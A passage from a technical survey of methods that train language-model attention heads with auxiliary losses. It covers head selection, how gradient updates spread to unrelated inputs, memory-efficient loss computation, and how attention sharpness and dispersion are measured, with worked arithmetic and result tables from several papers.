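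The ablations suggest that the choice of heads matters. Training eight heads with retrieval scores near zero gave an average of 43.2, better than the control but well below the 50.5 for heads drawn by score. In a separate test that always took the highest-scoring heads, the average rose from 40.5 with two heads to 44.7 with four and 49.4 with eight, then barely changed, reaching 50.0 with 64. When Liu and colleagues applied the loss to every head, training became unstable and performance collapsed. The random draw added little, averaging only 1.1 points more than the top eight heads.

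All six test sets consist of questions about documents in the prompt, so the results can't show whether the training changed how the model handles unrelated tasks, such as coding, arithmetic, conversation or refusing requests. The paper also acknowledges that the method can help the model find relevant documents only when the question comes after the passages.

Gupta and colleagues also use a contrastive attention loss. Their system can rank documents by attention alone, without generating text, and in that case the attention directly determines the output. MuDAF still relies on the rest of the network to turn better attention into a better answer.

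### A teacher that has seen the solution

A trainer can also get targets without relevance labels. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on competition mathematics and takes the targets from a frozen copy of the original model. The model being trained, the student, sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The frozen copy, the teacher, gets the problem, a verified solution and the student's attempt. It processes the attempt token by token without writing anything itself.

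At each token of the attempt, the researchers average the attention weights over all the heads in the last layer, separately for the student and the teacher. Because only the teacher can see the verified solution, they delete the teacher's weights on the solution and rescale the rest to sum to 1. If the teacher puts 0.60 on the solution, 0.30 on an earlier step and 0.10 on the problem, the student's target is 0.75 for the step and 0.25 for the problem. This gives a target for every position in the attempt, so nobody has to decide from which position the model should attend to the evidence.

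The output loss trains the student's next-token probabilities to match the teacher's. The attention loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two attention distributions are from their average. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change the loss, and it never exceeds 0.69. The scores below are average accuracies over four sets of competition problems.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | Output loss only | Output and attention loss |
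|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 28.75 | 29.04 | 34.02 |
| 4 billion | 46.80 | 42.36 | 50.76 |
| 8 billion | 47.57 | 49.45 | 55.42 |

The output-only runs limited the loss at each token differently, but this doesn't explain the gain. When Arib and colleagues used the same limit for output-only training of the smallest model, it scored 29.09.

On the smallest model, the average was highest, at 34.02, when the strength of the attention loss, λ, was 0.5. It was 33.75 at 0.25, 32.85 at 1.0 and 31.82 at 2.0. The researchers conclude that too large a λ puts matching the teacher's attention ahead of matching its predictions. Training with the attention loss alone gave 30.97. Hu and colleagues also found that an intermediate strength, 0.15, worked best for sign language.

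These values of λ don't carry over from one method to another, because the losses differ in size. Cross-entropy with a hard target is 2.3 when the relevant token has a weight of 0.10. The Jensen-Shannon loss on the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.0055 over the first 20 steps and 0.0029 over the last 20.

Such a small loss means that the student's attention was already very close to the teacher's when training began. The attention loss may have worked partly by keeping the student close to the original model. Output-only training needed such a constraint. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained that way, its training attempts grew from 1,100 to 6,100 tokens, with many more words such as "wait" and "maybe", and its accuracy fell. With the attention loss, the attempts stayed between 1,000 and 1,600 tokens.

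One of the ablations supports the same conclusion. The researchers moved the teacher's attention from the solution to the problem text instead of deleting it, either in proportion to the teacher's other attention or at random. The random version scored higher (32.15 against 31.39), and both beat output-only training. The anchor can't be the whole explanation, since the attention loss alone improved on the untrained model by 2.2 points. Training with a frozen teacher that hadn't seen the solution would show how much of the gain depends on the solution guiding the teacher's attention, but the paper doesn't include that control.

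Supervising only the last layer worked best, with an average of 34.02, compared with 32.54 for the last two layers and 31.04 for the last three. Arib and colleagues explain that the last layer works on representations that all the earlier layers have refined, and that its attention is more closely tied to the next token. They think earlier layers add broader patterns that dilute the signal.

The loss on the second-to-last layer seems to have done some harm itself, though each figure comes from a single training run. Using two layers halves the weight of the last layer's loss, which is like setting λ to 0.25. The model trained with that setting scored 33.75, so the halved weight can't account for the drop.

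Arib and colleagues never tested a middle layer on its own, though other methods work best on middle layers. The heads MuDAF trains are near the middle of the network. Hu and colleagues compared pairs of layers at different depths and found that training two middle layers raised BLEU from 8.06 to 8.69, while training the first or last layers helped less or not at all. The kind of target may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues' targets gave the model new information about where the evidence is, which a model has to collect before its last layers can use it. In Arib and colleagues' experiment, the teacher supplied a slightly adjusted version of the student's own attention.

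### Marks that the weights can't match

Human marks don't naturally form a distribution. If an annotator marks five words, each word gets a 1, but five attention weights can't all be 1 because they must sum to 1. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* reports that training the softmax weights directly on such marks "did not work out in practice".

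The researchers applied the loss to a sigmoid of each attention score instead:

βᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−sᵢ))

Each β lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the other tokens, so all five marked words can be close to 1. The model itself still uses the softmax weights, and the sigmoid exists only inside the loss. Because most words are unmarked, an ordinary error for each word would mostly train the model to ignore things. The researchers therefore used the Jaccard loss, which is 1 minus the overlap between the β values and the marks, divided by their union. (The paper's formula leaves out the "1 minus", presumably by mistake, since minimising the ratio itself would train the model to avoid the marked words.)

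The sigmoid loss can fall without any change in attention. In a 100-word text where the five marked words score 3 and all the others score −3, lowering every score by 1 reduces the Jaccard loss from 0.50 to 0.34 but leaves every softmax weight unchanged. A trainer who uses this loss should measure the attention weights separately.

The supervised models maintained their performance on hate speech and restaurant reviews but did worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers attribute this decline to instructing annotators not to highlight words that the two sentences share.

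These models were small recurrent networks with one attention layer. Early experiments on transformers like BERT gave the researchers little hope of finding a single layer or head that would match human marks. They also failed with softmax weights, but the translation and sign-language systems both trained softmax weights successfully after converting their marks into targets that sum to 1.

### Weights that the software never stores

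The other obstacle is memory. Most current models run on FlashAttention, a program that computes attention one block of keys at a time. For each query, it keeps the largest score so far and a running sum for the softmax, adds each block's contribution to the output, and discards the weights. This is fast because the program never writes the full table of weights to the graphics card's main memory, but it also means the table isn't available for computing an attention loss.

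For long texts, the table is too large to store. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StreamKL*, calculate that the student's and teacher's attention weights for one layer with 32 heads and 64,000 tokens take up 512 gigabytes, 3.6 times the memory of an Nvidia H200. A trainer can process the queries in groups, but small groups leave most of the GPU idle and large ones run out of memory.

StreamKL computes the KL divergence block by block as well. If Z is the log of the softmax's denominator, the log of each weight is its score minus Z, and so

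KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ a_teacher (s_teacher − s_student) + Z_student − Z_teacher

The program keeps only five running numbers for each query: the largest score and the sum for each of the two distributions, and the weighted difference between their scores. When a block contains a new largest score, the program rescales the totals. To get the gradient, it recomputes the weights one block at a time and subtracts the teacher's weights from the student's, which gives the a − t from the worked example.

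In the team's tests, StreamKL computed the loss up to 43 times as fast as plain PyTorch, the standard software for such work, and the gradient up to 14 times as fast. At 64,000 tokens, it used less than a ten-thousandth of the memory that the other programs needed to compute the loss. Recomputing the weights takes extra time, and on the older A100 card some programs that store them computed the gradient faster, but only for texts short enough to fit in memory. Arib and colleagues couldn't use StreamKL unchanged because it compares one head with one head, and they average the heads before comparing.

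Supervision with relevance labels often needs much less than the full table of attention weights. If the loss applies only where the answer begins, the weights for 64,000 tokens and 32 heads take about 4 megabytes. *Attend to Evidence* (2026), which trains models to attend to marked regions of an image, applies its loss at one layer, two-thirds of the way up, and to at most 64 tokens of each response. The attention-mass loss doesn't require individual weights, because it equals the log of the softmax's denominator over the whole text minus the log of the same sum over the relevant segment. MuDAF doesn't need the full table either, because its loss uses only one query and one average key per passage for each head.

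## Which attention heads are trained and how the change spreads

An attention loss usually covers a few heads and one kind of input, but it changes matrices that the model uses for every input. How much a head's attention changes on another input depends on how similar that input's vectors are to those in the training text.

### Why a change for one input reaches others

Take a head that compares a position with vector u to an earlier position with vector v. Combining its query and key matrices into a single matrix M gives the attention score as

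s = u′Mv/√d

where u′ is u written as a row. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, write the score in this form and prove that each training update to M is a weighted sum of products of token vectors.

For an attention loss, the weights in that sum are easy to find. Let h_q be the vector at the position where the loss applies, and hⱼ the vector at each earlier position j. With cross-entropy, the gradient on each score is aⱼ − tⱼ, the attention weight minus its target. A training step of size η therefore adds this to M:

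(η/√d) Σⱼ (tⱼ − aⱼ) h_q hⱼ′

For any other pair of vectors u and v, from any other text, the step changes the score by

(η/d) (u·h_q) Σⱼ (tⱼ − aⱼ)(hⱼ·v)

The factor u·h_q measures how closely the new reading position, u, resembles the one in training. The sum compares the new earlier position, v, with each earlier position in the training text. It is positive if v mostly resembles tokens whose weight was below target, and negative if those tokens' weight was above target. Attention changes most for pairs of positions that resemble the training pairs, and it doesn't change if u is perpendicular to h_q.

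The head from the earlier worked example put 0.70 of its attention on the sink, 0.10 on the relevant token, 0.15 on a distractor and 0.05 elsewhere. The values of t − a are therefore −0.70, 0.90, −0.15 and −0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every vector has length 1, the vectors for the four training tokens are perpendicular to each other, and η/d is 1.

| New pair | u·h_q | Similarity of v to the training tokens | Change in score |
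|---|---|---|---|
| Another question and its relevant passage | 0.8 | 0.5 with the relevant token | +0.36 |
| Another question and a distractor | 0.8 | 0.5 with the distractor | −0.06 |
| A line of code and a variable name | 0.3 | 0 with all four | 0 |
| A line of code and the sink | 0.3 | 1 with the sink | −0.21 |

The first row shows the generalisation the trainer wants, and the last row shows a side effect of the same formula. When the sink is the opening marker, its vector is the same in every text because the first token can attend only to itself, so its similarity to the training sink is always at the maximum. If the head had 0.90 of its attention on the sink and 0.10 on the variable name, this one step raises the variable name's weight to 0.12 without changing its score. Training that pulls attention off the sink can therefore make a head more active on texts that have little to do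 with the task.

The formula is a special case of a more general one, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) credits to Ren and Sutherland. After a small training step on one input, a model's prediction for another changes by roughly the learning rate times the error on the training input times the similarity between the two inputs. The similarity is measured by comparing the two inputs' gradients, so it depends on the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that this similarity stays fairly stable during training. If that also holds for attention losses, a trainer could estimate early which other predictions will change.

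The effects of output-only fine-tuning spread to other texts in the same way. Saponati and colleagues derived their result for the ordinary next-token loss, whose updates contain the same products of token vectors as those of an attention loss, but with different coefficients. An attention loss gives the trainer more control over those coefficients, but the update still reaches other texts.

### Where the formula is only approximate

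The formula is exact only if training changes M directly. Real models train the query and key matrices separately. Writing cⱼ for tⱼ − aⱼ, q and kⱼ for the query and keys in the training text, and q_u and k_v for those of the new pair, a small step changes the new score by about

(η/d) [(u·h_q) Σⱼ cⱼ(kⱼ·k_v) + (q_u·q) Σⱼ cⱼ(hⱼ·v)]

The similarities between keys and between queries now matter too. The scores of two tokens with perpendicular vectors can still move together if the head's key matrix gives the tokens similar keys. The sink's score changes again, falling for any position whose query resembles the training query, even if the vectors behind the two queries are perpendicular.

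*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) proves that, in a one-layer model, training two separate matrices amounts to a rescaled version of training their product. The proof assumes very small steps and two matrices that start out balanced in size. The rescaling grows with the matrices, so the head changes fastest along directions in which its scores are already large. A strong existing behaviour may therefore change more than the simple formula predicts.

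Other details make the prediction rougher. The Adam optimiser rescales the step for each parameter. Training also changes earlier layers, which changes the vectors u and v. In Llama3 8B, each group of four heads shares one key matrix, so training one head's keys also changes the scores of the other three. The formula is therefore better for identifying which inputs are at risk than for calculating how much they will change.

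### Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning

*Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* most directly tests how an attention loss affects other tasks. Cho, Luo and colleagues trained models to classify text from a few worked examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then an unlabelled fifth review. Induction heads at the last token attend to the four label words, and the model's answer tends to follow the label that gets more attention. The researchers therefore trained the attention and left the answer out of the loss, a method they call Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning (ABFT).

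For each prompt, a filter first picks the heads that count as induction heads. It adds up a head's attention from the last token to the label words and keeps the head if the sum exceeds

k/(k + log n)

where k is the number of worked examples and n the number of tokens. With four examples and 100 tokens, the threshold is about 0.46 (using natural logarithms). All other heads get a loss of 0. The loss for a head that passes is

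A × (sum of weights on wrong labels) + B × (sum of 1 − weight over correct labels)

A starts at 0.5 and B at 1. Suppose the unlabelled review is positive, and a head gives the two "positive" labels weights of 0.30 and 0.10 and the two "negative" labels 0.15 and 0.05. These weights total 0.60, so the head passes the filter, and its loss is 0.5 × 0.20 + 1.60 = 1.70. Moving 0.10 of attention from a wrong label to either correct one lowers the loss by 0.15.

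The reward for correct labels turns more heads into induction heads, which then pass the filter and add to the loss. The penalty on wrong labels reduces the number of heads that pass. A feedback controller raises A when that number grows and lowers it when the number falls.

Training updates the query and key matrices in every head and leaves the value and output matrices unchanged. Only heads that pass the filter contribute to the loss, but the gradient from those heads runs back through the earlier layers and also changes heads that the filter rejected.

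With 512 training examples per dataset, ABFT raised the average accuracy of all nine models tested, by 2.3 to 17.6 points. The eight datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment, spotting hate speech and sorting questions by type. Llama3 8B rose from 66.6% to 80.2%. On GPT2-Large, ABFT scored 63.2%, compared with 53.8% for MetaICL, a method that trains the whole model on 3.55 million examples. That comparison favours ABFT, because MetaICL trains on a broad mix of tasks, while ABFT trains on the task it is tested on.

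After training, attention had moved from the sink and ordinary words to the correct labels, mainly in the middle and later layers. The answers also depended less on which worked examples the prompt contained. In Llama3 8B, the share of predictions that agreed across different sets of examples rose from 77% to 92%.

The researchers also tested the trained Llama3 8B on prompts where none of the worked examples had the correct label. Its induction heads almost stopped attending to the labels, and the model did better than with no examples. A head trained to attend to the correct label doesn't necessarily attend to a wrong one when the correct one is missing, probably because the loss also penalises attention to wrong labels.

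### Losses on other tasks

The researchers then tested each trained model on datasets it had not been trained on. For comparison, they trained the same models on the output text alone, also with low-rank adapters. All four models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and the figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Model | Before training | ABFT, same task | ABFT, other tasks | Output-only, same task | Output-only, other tasks |
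|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 66.02 | 72.54 | 64.34 | 78.33 | 61.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B | 72.61 | 78.21 | 67.21 | 78.26 | 63.62 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75.29 | 79.64 | 64.96 | 82.09 | 62.24 |
| Llama3 56B | 70.95 | 79.52 | 67.32 | 82.80 | 64.86 |

Both kinds of training made every model worse on other tasks. With ABFT, Qwen gained 4.4 points on the trained task and lost 10.3 on the others. Output-only training lost between 2.5 and 3.6 points more than ABFT, so the paper's description of ABFT as harmless is true only by comparison.

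Part of this advantage may exist because the models learned less from ABFT. On three of the four, output-only training also gained more on the trained task. The DeepSeek model gives the fairest comparison, since the two methods ended up level on the trained task. It lost 5.4 points on other tasks with ABFT and 9.0 with output-only training, so the attention loss did seem to do less damage for the same benefit. However, the runs may have differed in more than the loss function. Output-only training kept the large matrix that turns vectors into word probabilities in full precision with gradients switched on. If training also updated that matrix, the updates could have caused some of the extra damage.

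Cho and colleagues explain the losses with a distinction from their earlier work between two kinds of induction head. Intrinsic heads do the same work on any task, while task-induced heads become induction heads only in response to a particular task. They argue that training harms other tasks only when it changes intrinsic heads. On this account, output-only training does the most damage because it changes all heads. The paper doesn't test this by training the two kinds separately.

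The formula for spread fits this explanation without requiring two distinct kinds of head. In all eight datasets, the prompt ends with a short field name and a colon, such as "sentiment:" or "emotion:". The vectors at that last position are probably similar across datasets, so u·h_q is large and the change carries over to other tasks. But what the head learned about matching film reviews to "positive" may be wrong for matching questions to "location". The other tasks were all classification tasks in nearly the same format, and the paper has no results for coding, conversation or refusals.

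The researchers also removed the filter, so every head was trained as an induction head. This required switching off the controller too, so the filter's effect is the difference between the last two columns.

| Model | Before training | Full ABFT | No controller | No controller, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 67.55 | 79.59 | 76.86 | 75.57 |
| Llama3 8B | 66.60 | 80.20 | 80.07 | 70.39 |
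| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B | 72.61 | 78.21 | 73.35 | 73.51 |

Removing the filter lowered accuracy by almost 10 points for Llama3 and about 1 point for Falcon3, and made no real difference for the DeepSeek model. The researchers conclude that some other heads must keep their own functions for the model to learn from examples in a prompt. That seems right for Llama3, and Liu and colleagues also limited their attention loss to a few heads, eight in MuDAF. But the table only covers the trained task, and the paper doesn't report how models trained without the filter did on other tasks, so it's unknown whether training only selected heads limits how far the change spreads.

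### Training with retrieval heads removed

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, also aimed training at particular heads but report no decline in general ability. Their method, RetMask, uses retrieval heads only to produce the training data and applies no loss term to attention.

Ma and Okazaki ran the copying test for retrieval heads and selected the heads that scored above a threshold, 40 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 79 in Qwen3-8B. They then made a damaged copy of each model by setting these heads' output to zero. The original and the copy answered the same requests from a large collection of real chats, and the resulting pairs of answers make up the training data.

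The last step is direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a model to prefer one answer to another. For a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ(β [log π(y₊)/π₀(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ the sigmoid function, and β a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. If the two answers differ mainly in how well they use earlier text, training mostly strengthens that ability.

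In Llama, the training raised the retrieval scores of the 40 intended heads by 0.051 on average and those of the other heads by 0.001. A trainer can therefore strengthen chosen heads with a loss that depends only on text.

On HELMET, a set of tests with long inputs, Llama's average at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68. Masking the same number of randomly chosen non-retrieval heads gave 47.19, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on masking retrieval heads specifically. The largest relative gain was in citing sources, from 3.09 to 5.25. Training on a second collection of chats gave a similar average, 48.83. The model improved on long inputs even though requests in the first collection averaged only 64 tokens and answers 495.

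The other models gained less. Qwen3 went from 44.73 to 45.62 at the same length, slightly below the 45.86 from masking heads at random. Olmo-3-7B scored 35.07 both before and after training at 64,000 tokens, the longest input it accepts.

Ma and Okazaki attribute these differences to how concentrated retrieval is. In Llama, a small group of heads does most of the retrieval, so removing them makes the answers clearly worse and the pairs provide a strong training signal. In Olmo, retrieval is spread across many heads. When the top ones are removed, the rest compensate, so the two answers are about equally good and provide little training signal. *HydraHead* (2026) describes the same problem in tests that remove a single head, where a backup head can take over and make the removed one look less important than it is.

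The explanation is plausible but rests on three models that also differ in other ways. Ma and Okazaki tried a fourth, Gemma-3-12B, but had to drop it because it could no longer write fluently without its retrieval heads. Apparently the method can also fail when retrieval is too closely tied to other functions.

For general abilities, they report these scores before and after training:

| Test | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Olmo-3 7B |
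|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.62 → 0.64 |
| Science (GPQA) | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.53 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Llama, the model that benefited most, scored slightly lower in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The drop in coding is about five of HumanEval's 164 problems, which could easily be chance, since each figure comes from a single training run. The gain in science could be chance for the same reason. The results rule out large losses on these tests but not small ones.

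RetMask doesn't show that an attention loss on the same heads would be equally safe. Its preferred answers are the model's own, so training on them should do little to change how the model normally writes. Its learning rate was also very low, and its loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. ABFT uses labels from outside the model and makes no such comparison. The tests also differ. ABFT's performance dropped on tasks that closely resembled the training task, where the formula for spread predicts the largest changes.

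### What heads do on ordinary text

ABFT and RetMask both choose heads by their behaviour on one kind of task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic for checking what a head does on other text. The tool shows a head's attention over a broad sample of text and breaks its scores down into features, which are directions in the model's vectors that represent something recognisable. The researchers applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5 and found that a head's behaviour on general text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

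One early-layer head was known to help the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, it also does two unrelated things. It connects the parts of long words that the tokeniser has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776". After identifying the behaviour with years, the researchers had to test every year to discover that the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years.

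Another head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were of that kind. It seems to attend to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as an answer option, a sentiment label or a speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general behaviour but aren't sure, partly because they have no precise description to test.

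A controlled test of a third head gave a clear result, but it explained only part of what the head does. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one of them didn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. Many of the ordinary texts that activated the head didn't fit this pattern. In one, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

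These cases matter for attention supervision because a trainer who selects heads on one task sees only one of their uses. They also suggest that a head with several unrelated uses isn't always the riskier choice. In the line-width head, the queries and keys for the three behaviours form separate clusters. If the clusters really have little in common, the formula predicts that training the head on years would barely affect line breaks. (The clusters come from a method that subtracts the average first, so the three may share more than they appear to.)

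The answer-selection head could spread a change further, although it may have only one behaviour. Its key matrix gives similar keys to features that are almost perpendicular in the model's vectors, so training the head to choose better among multiple-choice options could also change which sentiment label or speaker it attends to. That would help if all these tasks need the same correction, but if the training labels reflect a peculiarity of the training task, the error could spread just as widely. Nobody has yet trained such a head and measured the effect on its other uses.

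### Choosing heads on one task

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Bair et al., 2026) provides evidence that small groups of heads can be specific to a task. Removing some groups badly hurts one task but largely spares unrelated ones. Retraining a head can have different effects from removing it, however, because a retrained head still produces output that may be wrong for another task, while a removed head contributes nothing and other heads may compensate for it.

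It's also uncertain how many of the heads behind a function a selection test finds. In each of several models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads that most clearly behaved like induction heads. This eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repeated text, depending on the model. By contrast, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that three or four heads were necessary for an artificial induction task in three models of about a billion parameters. In OLMo 1B, removing three heads cut accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%, though accuracy was already very low. A filter like ABFT's may catch nearly all the relevant heads in one model and only a small fraction in another.

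A head can contain information about a task without being a good place to change the model's behaviour, so choosing heads by the information they contain can fail. In one task from *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling models through their internals, 650 heads each contained enough information for a simple classifier to separate the examples perfectly. The control method had to choose 48 heads, so its choice among the tied heads was arbitrary. Changing the chosen heads' output produced the desired behaviour in 0% of cases.

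Where a head attends is a limited guide on its own. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that create induction heads. A version of its method that considered only where a head attends did worse than one that also considered what the head copies. The paper also found that heads don't change independently. In a model with 160 million parameters, some induction heads grew stronger while others weakened, whereas in a smaller model most changed in the same direction. Training a chosen group of heads could therefore shift work to or from heads outside that group.

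A trainer can at least look at how candidate heads behave on ordinary text before training them. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version of HeadVis that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The Haiku cases suggest that browsing will reveal some of a head's other uses and miss others, so it can't replace testing the trained model on other tasks.

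### Leaving the attention matrices alone

Another option is to freeze the query and key matrices and train something smaller. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, learn one number per head that sets how strongly the head contributes. In the 7-billion-parameter LongChat model, switching off a single head could raise or lower accuracy on a retrieval task by about 20 points. Learned attention gates are a related method that also scales what attention passes on.

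Lee and colleagues trained the model's 1,024 head strengths on 50 generated examples. Accuracy at 31,000 tokens rose from 32% to 80%, as much as with low-rank adapters that had about 4,000 times as many parameters. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 42.53 to 42.34. They don't give an MMLU score for the adapters, so it's unclear whether training fewer parameters protected general knowledge. A changed head strength applies to every text, so this method limits the kind of change but not which texts it affects.

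Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval from Within*, went further and kept the supervision out of the part of the model that writes answers. They used T5Gemma2, in which an encoder turns each passage into vectors and a decoder attends to those vectors while it writes. They stored 759,000 encoded passages and trained the decoder's attention to search them.

The method, INTRA, works in two passes. For the first, it adds a few trainable vectors, called retrieval tokens, to the end of the question. The frozen decoder processes the question together with ten passages from a keyword search. INTRA then combines the decoder's queries from all layers into a weighted sum, with trainable weights. To score each stored passage, it compares each resulting query vector with the passage's vectors, takes the best match, and adds up these matches.

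The loss is a cross-entropy that rewards high scores for the gold passages, much like the attention losses described earlier. Training updates only the retrieval tokens and the layer weights, about 164,000 parameters in total. In the second pass, the decoder answers the question from the highest-scoring passages, without the retrieval tokens.

Since M never changes, the formula for spread gives 0 for every pair of vectors. Given the same question and passages, the decoder computes exactly what it did before the retrieval training. The supervision can affect an answer only by changing which passages the decoder receives, and a user who doesn't want that can go back to ordinary search.

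The table compares INTRA with the baseline with the best average, a 4-billion-parameter search model followed by a reranker. The same decoder generated all the answers, and the scores are F1.

| Test set | Search model and reranker | INTRA |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53.6 | 60.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| MuSiQue | 22.5 | 23.3 |
| Natural Questions | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| Average | 47.5 | 50.9 |

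INTRA did better on the first three sets, whose questions need several passages, and slightly worse on the last, where one passage is often enough. Hoffer and colleagues explain that ordinary search finds passages that resemble the question, whereas the decoder's queries reflect the information needed for the answer. For example, if a question asks about the director of a prize-winning film, the passage about the director may share few words with the question. On HotpotQA, INTRA's top ten passages included both the linking passage and the answer passage in 64.1% of cases, compared with 54.3% for a search based on similarity to the question. Removing the passages that INTRA ranked higher also hurt the answer more.

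The available version of T5Gemma2 couldn't answer questions, so Hoffer and colleagues first fine-tuned its decoder on other data with the ordinary output loss. They don't report how this affected its other abilities. The later training with relevance labels left the decoder unchanged.

Freezing the decoder also prevents training from correcting how it uses the passages. If the decoder misses a passage or combines two facts wrongly, better search won't fix the error. On MuSiQue, only 13.9% of its answers matched the correct one exactly. INTRA also needs a separate encoder, so it doesn't work in models such as Llama and Qwen, where the same layers process the passages and generate the answer.

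## When attention becomes sharper

A loss with relevance labels trains attention to put its weight on the right tokens. Many papers on training attention instead describe the goal as making it sharper, which means concentrating the weight on fewer tokens. The two often happen together, but training can put more of a head's weight on the right tokens while making its attention less sharp.

### Measuring sharpness

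The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 when one token gets all the attention and log n when n tokens share it equally. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Because the maximum entropy grows with the length of the text, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) divides entropy by log n before comparing texts of different lengths. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) uses the effective context size, 1/Σ aᵢ², where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i. This is roughly the number of tokens that share the attention. The simplest measure is the largest single weight.

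None of these measures depends on which tokens get the weight. Attention mass on the relevant segment does, but computing it requires labels.

The head in the earlier worked example divided its attention among the sink, the relevant token, a distractor and everything else. The table shows that head's attention over three training steps with the cross-entropy loss.

| | Weight on relevant token | Largest weight | Entropy | Effective context size |
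|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.70 (sink) | 0.91 | 1.9 |
| After one step | 0.32 | 0.45 (sink) | 1.19 | 3.0 |
| After two steps | 0.56 | 0.56 (relevant) | 1.09 | 2.5 |
| After three steps | 0.71 | 0.71 (relevant) | 0.89 | 1.9 |

The first step triples the weight on the relevant token but makes the head less sharp by every measure, because most of the new weight comes from the sink. After three steps, the relevant token has taken the sink's place, but the head is about as sharp as it was at the start, so a researcher who tracked only entropy would conclude that training had changed almost nothing.

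Entropy is more useful here if we leave out the sink. When we rescale the other three weights to sum to 1 at each step, their entropy falls from 1.01 to 0.92 in the first step, so attention does become sharper among the tokens with content.

Averaging attention over heads can also hide how sharp each head is. If one head attends only to passage 6 and another only to passage 14, each has an entropy of 0, but their averaged attention has an entropy of 0.69. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports this pattern in an image model. The model's heads had lower entropy on average than those of the original model, DINOv2, but their combined attention had high entropy because different heads covered different parts of the image.

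### Why attention spreads out in long texts

Suppose the highest score in a head is M and no other score is more than D below it. The top token adds exp(M) to the softmax's denominator, and each of the other n − 1 tokens adds at least exp(M − D). Dividing by exp(M) gives a limit on the largest weight:

largest weight ≤ 1/(1 + (n − 1) exp(−D))

The head reaches this limit when every other token scores exactly D below the top one. The same reasoning limits the attention mass on a passage. With D = 10, the limits are:

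| Tokens in the text | One token | A passage of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | over 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

A head can therefore keep most of its attention on a passage even when it can no longer focus on any single word. But the last column assumes that all 100 tokens get the top score. If only five do, those five can together get at most 0.10 of the attention at a million tokens.

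In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that this spreading, which they call dispersion, must eventually happen in ordinary transformers. A model has a finite vocabulary and its layers are continuous functions, so the scores in each head stay within fixed bounds however long the text is. In a text of n tokens, every attention weight must therefore shrink towards 0 in proportion to 1/n as n grows. The proof covers heads that attend to the whole text.

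The bounds vary a lot between heads. When Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the difference between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. With a difference of 5.7, no token in that file can get more than 7% of a head's attention. But the widest difference was 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger one, and even 14.8 would allow one token among a million to get 73% of the attention. Attention must disperse as the input grows without limit, but some heads may stay sharp at any length that people actually use.

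### Sharpness learned on short texts

For a head to keep the same top weight in a longer text, the gap between its top score and the others must grow by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. If the relevant token scores 10 above every other token, the head gives it a weight of 0.96 in a text of 1,000 tokens. In a text of a million tokens, the gap would have to be 16.9 to produce the same weight.

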